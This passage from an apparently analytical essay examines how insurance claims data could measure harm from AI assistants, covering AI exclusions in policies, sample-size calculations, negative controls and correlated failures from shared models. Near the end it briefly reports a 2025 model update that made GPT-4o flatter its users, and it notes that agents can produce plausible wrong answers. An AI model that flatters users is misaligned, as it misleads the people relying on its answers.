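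None of these figures measures harm, because a session log records only what the agent did and what the user clicked. If the agent's change causes an outage six weeks later, the outage appears in the records of the company that runs the software, but the session log looks the same as if the change had worked.

### How little harm the studies counted

Only three of these studies counted harm to anyone over a known amount of use. The table shows how wide a range of effects is consistent with each study's results. The interval in the first row was calculated as if every visit were independent, so the true interval is somewhat wider.

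| Study | Use of the assistant | Harm counted | With AI | Without AI | Range of effects that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 20,589 visits | Not feeling better after eight days | 3.8% | 4.3% | 24% fewer to 3% more |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 4,693 patients | Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 | 94 | Odds 45% lower to 8% higher, after adjustment |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 4,693 patients | Death or hospital admission | 14 | 17 | Odds 70% lower to 94% higher, after adjustment |
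| Gommers and colleagues | About 53,000 women | Interval cancer | About 82 | About 93 | 35% fewer to 18% more |

All the intervals include both zero effect and a benefit as large as that of AEB on Mazdas. The other studies used measures that come before harm (detection rates and errors in notes), or measured speed or use. These are easier to count because they occur in every visit, task or session, but they can be only loosely related to outcomes. In the clinics, the errors that doctors found in notes fell by 13% to 32% in most categories, but two trials totaling almost 50,000 visits could not show that patients did better.

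The Anthropic logs cover 400,000 sessions, many times the use in any of the medical trials except the mammography one, but they contain no outcomes. Harm is recorded elsewhere, in hospitals, incident trackers and insurers' files, often without any note of whether an AI assistant was involved.

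## What a claims study of AI assistants would need

Insurers already pay for some of the harm that AI assistants cause, because most business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. The kind of harm determines which policy pays. If a clinician follows an assistant's bad advice and a patient suffers, the claim falls under medical liability. An accountant or lawyer who passes on an assistant's mistake relies on professional liability cover, also called errors and omissions. Technology liability covers a software company whose AI-written code fails a customer, and cyber insurance may pay if an attacker tricks an assistant into leaking files.

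Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that do not mention AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and gains if firms think their existing policies are inadequate. The co-authors include people from large insurers, universities and AI companies.

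Insurers therefore hold the claims, but they can't easily tell which ones involve AI. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study* sorts 10,402 cyber claims from 2020 to 2024 by cause. Its categories include ransomware, phishing and staff mistakes, but not AI. If an employee sent out an assistant's error, the claim would presumably fall under staff mistakes.

### Exclusions, new policies and missing counts

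Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026. One applies to general liability insurance, which mostly pays for injuries and damage to outsiders. It removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Rosanes (2026) reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force by August.

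Exclusions in professional liability matter more for measuring assistants, because that cover pays for ordinary mistakes at work. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a broad AI exclusion that applies to this cover, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) describes exclusions spreading through errors and omissions policies generally. Once an insurer excludes AI, it can stop paying those claims while the harm continues. A fall in AI claims after January 2026 might therefore reflect new policy wording, much as Level 2 crash reports dropped out of the federal data when the reporting rules changed.

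Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has backed guarantees of a model's performance since 2018. Armilla, a specialist agency, launched a liability policy in 2025 and now offers limits of up to 25 million dollars. AIUC offers up to 50 million and ties its cover to an audit. These insurers could count claims most easily because they know which clients use AI. But they have few clients, and firms willing to be audited are probably more careful than most.

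In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a public position on 461 of the combinations. Of these, they offered cover in 53% and excluded the threat in 20%, and the rest were ambiguous. The 53% is an upper limit because Leung and colleagues coded public statements, not the policy wording that would decide a claim.

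No insurer appears to have published a count of claims involving AI assistants. The nearest figure is from Trout and colleagues, who report that US consumers filed about 800 lawsuits over AI in 2025, up 140% from 2024. Without a measure of how much people used AI, that count can't show whether AI became more or less dangerous to use.

AIUC has tried to estimate an incident rate by dividing an index of public incidents by an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years (1 − (2 ÷ 4.5)² = 0.80). A decline is plausible, but the incident index relies partly on public reports. If journalists stopped writing about routine chatbot errors, the measured rate would fall even if safety had not improved. Trout and colleagues themselves call the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

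### What cyber insurers have learned

Cyber insurance is the nearest precedent, because insurers and brokers have compared the claims of firms with and without particular security measures. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, for example, the broker Marsh McLennan matched its clients' cyber claims to their answers on a long security questionnaire.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, reports that firms were 5.58 times less likely to have a claim (an 82% reduction) if they "hardened" their systems, for instance by closing unneeded connections. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, had the smallest effect of the eleven measures, a 1.44-fold (31%) reduction.

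An 82% reduction is far larger than the effect of AEB on any type of claim, and hardening alone is unlikely to explain it. Well-run firms probably harden their systems, train their staff and monitor their networks. Because Marsh McLennan tested each measure separately, these firms would make all three look effective.

Another study in the review contains an accidental negative control. After a ransomware attack, 69% of firms with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, against 81% of firms without it. A second login step does not restore locked files, so the difference suggests that firms with it were generally better prepared. The bias can also go the other way, since banks invest heavily in security and still suffer many attacks because criminals target them.

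The 31% is also small compared with the result of a Microsoft study, in which multi-factor authentication cut takeovers of individual accounts by 99%. Dilution could explain the whole gap. If about a third of claims begin with a stolen login, near-perfect protection of logins would reduce claims by about a third. The reduction would be smaller if firms used multi-factor authentication inconsistently, just as lane departure warnings did little for drivers who turned them off.

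Marsh McLennan has since started to measure how thoroughly firms use each tool. In its *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), each 25-percentage-point increase in the share of a firm's computers with threat-detection software was associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach. Phishing-resistant login checks were associated with a 9% lower chance than weaker ones. But firms that rehearsed their response to a breach were also 13% less likely to have a serious incident, although rehearsals mainly help after a breach. The company thinks planning encourages better habits. It is just as likely that well-run firms rehearse more, and a bias of 13% would be enough to produce the 9% and 10% results too.

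Randomised trials would solve this, but few firms would agree to go without protection. "No one wants to be in the control group," says Daniel Woods, a researcher at the cyber insurer Coalition, in Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*. METR found the same reluctance among software developers, but Penda's clinicians accepted random assignment, so researchers may still be able to run randomised trials in workplaces that have not yet adopted an AI assistant.

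### Matching a car study part by part

HLDI's method needs a list of equipped cars, a measure of exposure and claims sorted by coverage. The Level 2 studies showed that the method also needs records of use, road type and software version. Most of these have a counterpart for AI assistants.

| Part of a car study | Counterpart for an AI assistant | Does it exist? | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
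| List of cars built with the feature | List of firms and staff with access | Yes | The assistant's seller and the employer |
| Insured vehicle year | Insured firm-year, or number of tasks | Firm-years yes, task counts only in some workplaces | Insurers hold firm-years, employers hold task counts |
| Coverage type | Medical, professional, technology or cyber liability | Yes, but usually with no mark for AI | Insurers |
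| Engagement record | Log of whether the assistant worked on a task | Yes | AI providers and some employers |
| Road type | Kind of task and its difficulty | Partly | Employers' case files, AI providers' usage data |
| Software version | Model version, instructions and connected tools | Model version yes, the rest if someone logged it | AI providers and firms that build on their models |

A cyber insurer usually learns about its clients from a questionnaire, which goes out of date. Underwriters interviewed for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) said that a client's risk can change greatly during a policy without the insurer knowing. A yes-or-no question about AI would be even less useful, because a firm that uses it to summarise a few emails and one that runs hundreds of agents would both answer yes.

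Trout and colleagues propose that AI providers give insurers usage data if the client agrees, much as some commercial vehicles send driving data to motor insurers. The data could include the model version, how often the client uses it and which tools it can operate. Several of Trout's co-authors work for AI companies or insurers, so the proposal has some support among those who would have to carry it out.

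The larger gap is the lack of an identifier like the VIN, which appears in the carmaker's list, the insurance policy and the police report. A claim against an accountant includes the client and tax year but not the session in which an assistant drafted the return. Penda could link its alerts to patients because AI Consult ran inside the medical record. Other employers could make a similar link by saving in each case file which assistant and version worked on the task and whether a person changed the result. The insurer would not need the conversation, which may contain confidential material.

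### A worked design

Suppose an insurer covers many accountancy firms, half of which have an assistant that drafts tax returns. Errors in returns cause 10% of all claims. Staff use the assistant on 40% of returns, which cuts the risk of a claim from those returns by 30%. These numbers are invented. The dilution formula gives a fall in total claims at firms with the assistant of 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.012, or 1.2%.

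To find how many claims the study needs, let *N* be the total across two groups of firms with equal exposure. Each group files about *N*/2 claims. The logarithm of the ratio between the two claim rates then has a variance of about 2/*N* + 2/*N* = 4/*N*, so its standard error is 2/√*N*. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors from zero. Solving for *N* gives

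$$N = \frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(\ln \text{rate ratio})^2}$$

A fall of 1.2% means a rate ratio of 0.988, for which the formula gives a required sample of about 215,000 claims. The table shows how much that number drops when the study counts fewer irrelevant claims.

| Claims counted | Expected fall | Claims needed | All claims the insurer must collect to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1.2% | 215,000 | 215,000 |
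| Only claims about tax returns | 12% | 1,900 | 19,000 |
| Only claims about tax returns, split by whether staff used the assistant | 30% | 250 | 2,500 |

The last row assumes equal numbers of returns with and without the assistant. This design needs the fewest claims, but it has the same problem as Tesla's mileage figures, since staff may give the assistant the easy returns. The middle row avoids that problem by comparing whole firms, so it is the better main analysis.

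Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) gives rates of roughly one to five cyber claims a year per 100 policies in Europe and the UK. If accountancy firms filed three a year per 100 policies, the middle design would need about 640,000 policy years to reach its 19,000 claims, and the first design would need about 7.2 million. HLDI's Mazda study had 11.3 million vehicle years, but NetDiligence's cyber claims data, which covers five years and many insurers, would supply only about half of the 19,000 claims.

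The insurer would have to decide which claims concern tax returns before seeing which firms had the assistant. Otherwise, the person sorting the files might unconsciously move doubtful claims into or out of the group that the assistant could affect. The study should also start early. If 90% of firms already had the assistant, the middle design would need about 5,300 relevant claims instead of 1,900, because so few would come from the comparison group.

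A good negative control would be claims over mistakes in work that the assistant can't affect, such as advice that partners give in person. Careless firms should have more of these claims too, so a difference between the groups would reveal bias. If all of the other 17,000 claims qualified, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4%. A smaller bias could go unnoticed, and a 4% bias would be a third of the size of the 12% effect.

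This control fails if the assistant changes the rest of the firm's work. Staff might use the time they save to check other files, or they might take on more clients and rush. A second control is claims about returns that firms finished before they got the assistant, which it cannot have affected. Professional liability claims often arrive years after the work, so there should be some to count. If firms with the assistant also had 12% fewer claims about those older returns, the assistant would not explain the difference.

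The insurer could also divide the number of claims about tax returns in each group by the number of control claims, as crash researchers divide by the number of cars struck from behind. It would then not need to know how many tasks each firm did, and the study would need only slightly more relevant claims, about 2,100 instead of about 1,900.

### Models that change before the claims arrive

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists conditions that make a risk insurable, including many similar and independent units, losses with a definite time, place, amount and cause, and a calculable chance of loss. A claims study needs nearly the same conditions. Car crashes come close to meeting them, but mistakes by AI assistants often don't.

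The chance of loss is hard to calculate because the product keeps changing. Trout and colleagues put the cycle of development, use and learning at about eight months for AI agents, compared with ten years for cars. Collecting 640,000 policy years within eight months would take 960,000 insured firms, all using the same assistant. Claims data can also take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then the model has probably changed.

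Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to use test results in place of claims history. Testers would run the client's current system on realistic tasks to estimate how often it fails, and attack it to find how badly it can fail. There is some encouraging evidence from nuclear power, where insurers with very little accident data estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time estimated one in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

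Tests are better than nothing, and they measure the system that the client has now, but they don't show what happens in ordinary use. New cars avoided every collision in AAA's track tests, but AEB prevents only about half of real rear-end crashes. The two results cover different conditions, but an insurer who set prices from the track result would have overestimated how many crashes AEB prevents. AIUC sells a certificate that requires quarterly tests, so it has a commercial interest in this answer. Insurers could check whether tests predict claims by recording test scores when they sell a policy and comparing them with later claims.

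### Harm that never becomes a claim

Claims would miss more of the harm from AI assistants than they miss in motor insurance. A driver knows when a car has hit something, but a client may never learn that an assistant left out a tax deduction, and an agent can appear to work normally while producing plausible wrong answers. Someone who does notice has to prove who was at fault, and many disputes end in private settlements. The missing share would probably be largest for small, scattered losses.

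This would distort the comparison between firms only if the two groups missed different shares of their mistakes. That could happen if an assistant's errors are fluent and well formatted, and so harder to spot than a person's. Claims would then fall even if errors did not. The insurer could check by having experts audit a random sample of finished work from both groups, without knowing which group each piece came from, as the Penda panel did with clinical notes.

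AI incidents also have no standard report form. Police reports of car crashes all record a place, a time and the vehicles involved. Trout and colleagues suggest a shared list of fields for AI incidents, including the model and version, the type of harm, the estimated loss and the cause. They want insurers to pool these records in one database and fund a research body like IIHS.

Insurers have pooled claims files before, to find out what was going wrong in anaesthesia. They set up the project with American anaesthetists after malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s. Deaths under anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues describe the project as a major driver of that fall. It may well have been, but the evidence is another before-and-after comparison, and medicine changed in many ways over those years.

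Competition is the main obstacle to a shared database. US law already lets insurers pool claims data, but an insurer in a new market hopes to profit from knowing more than its rivals. Large cyber insurers did not form their joint data company, CyberAcuView, until 2021. Clients also have reason not to report failures, since a written account can become evidence in court. Trout and colleagues accept that governments will probably have to require reports of severe incidents, because voluntary schemes will miss the embarrassing ones.

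### Disasters and shared models

Claim frequency is a poor measure of rare, very large losses. The invented study would count a late filing penalty and the collapse of a client's business as one claim each, and it might not include a collapse at all. Measuring the average payment doesn't solve this, because one enormous claim can outweigh thousands of small ones, and whether such a claim occurs during the study is mostly luck.

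Trout and colleagues propose ways to pay for these losses, but not ways to measure them. AI developers could form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did after the Three Mile Island accident, and governments could cover losses above roughly 50 billion dollars. The nuclear mutual also rewarded operators for passing inspections, which is probably the more useful precedent because it reduces risk without needing accident data.

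Shared models cause a different statistical problem, because users' claims may not be independent. Two Mazda drivers mostly crash for unrelated reasons, but one faulty update can affect every user of a model within days. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and withdrew the update about a week later. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of business use.

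The sample-size formula assumes that claims are independent. Suppose that faults in the shared model push the claim rate of the firms using it up or down by a typical proportion *σ*, however many firms there are. The variance of the estimate becomes

$$\frac{4}{N} + \sigma^2$$

If *σ* is 3%, the middle design needs about 3,400 relevant claims instead of 1,900. If it is 5%, no number of claims gives an 80% chance of detecting the 12% fall, because the standard error would have to be at most 0.128 ÷ 2.8 = 0.046 and the shared faults alone make it 0.05. Adding firms that use the same model would not help. The study would have to cover several models, or a long enough period for different faults to average out.

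The same correlation worries insurers, because thousands of clients could claim at once. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses correlated across insurers' clients. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes that private insurers cover ordinary failures by individual agents, and that a public or pooled fund cover shocks from model updates.

Trout and colleagues suggest that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model. This would protect insurers but remove from their records many of the claims that a study of AI assistants most needs. To enforce the exclusion, an insurer would have to show whether the model or the client's own setup caused the loss, which requires logs of the model version, inputs and outputs. Insurers who adopt the exclusion would therefore have a commercial reason to make clients keep these logs, which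 a claims study now lacks.
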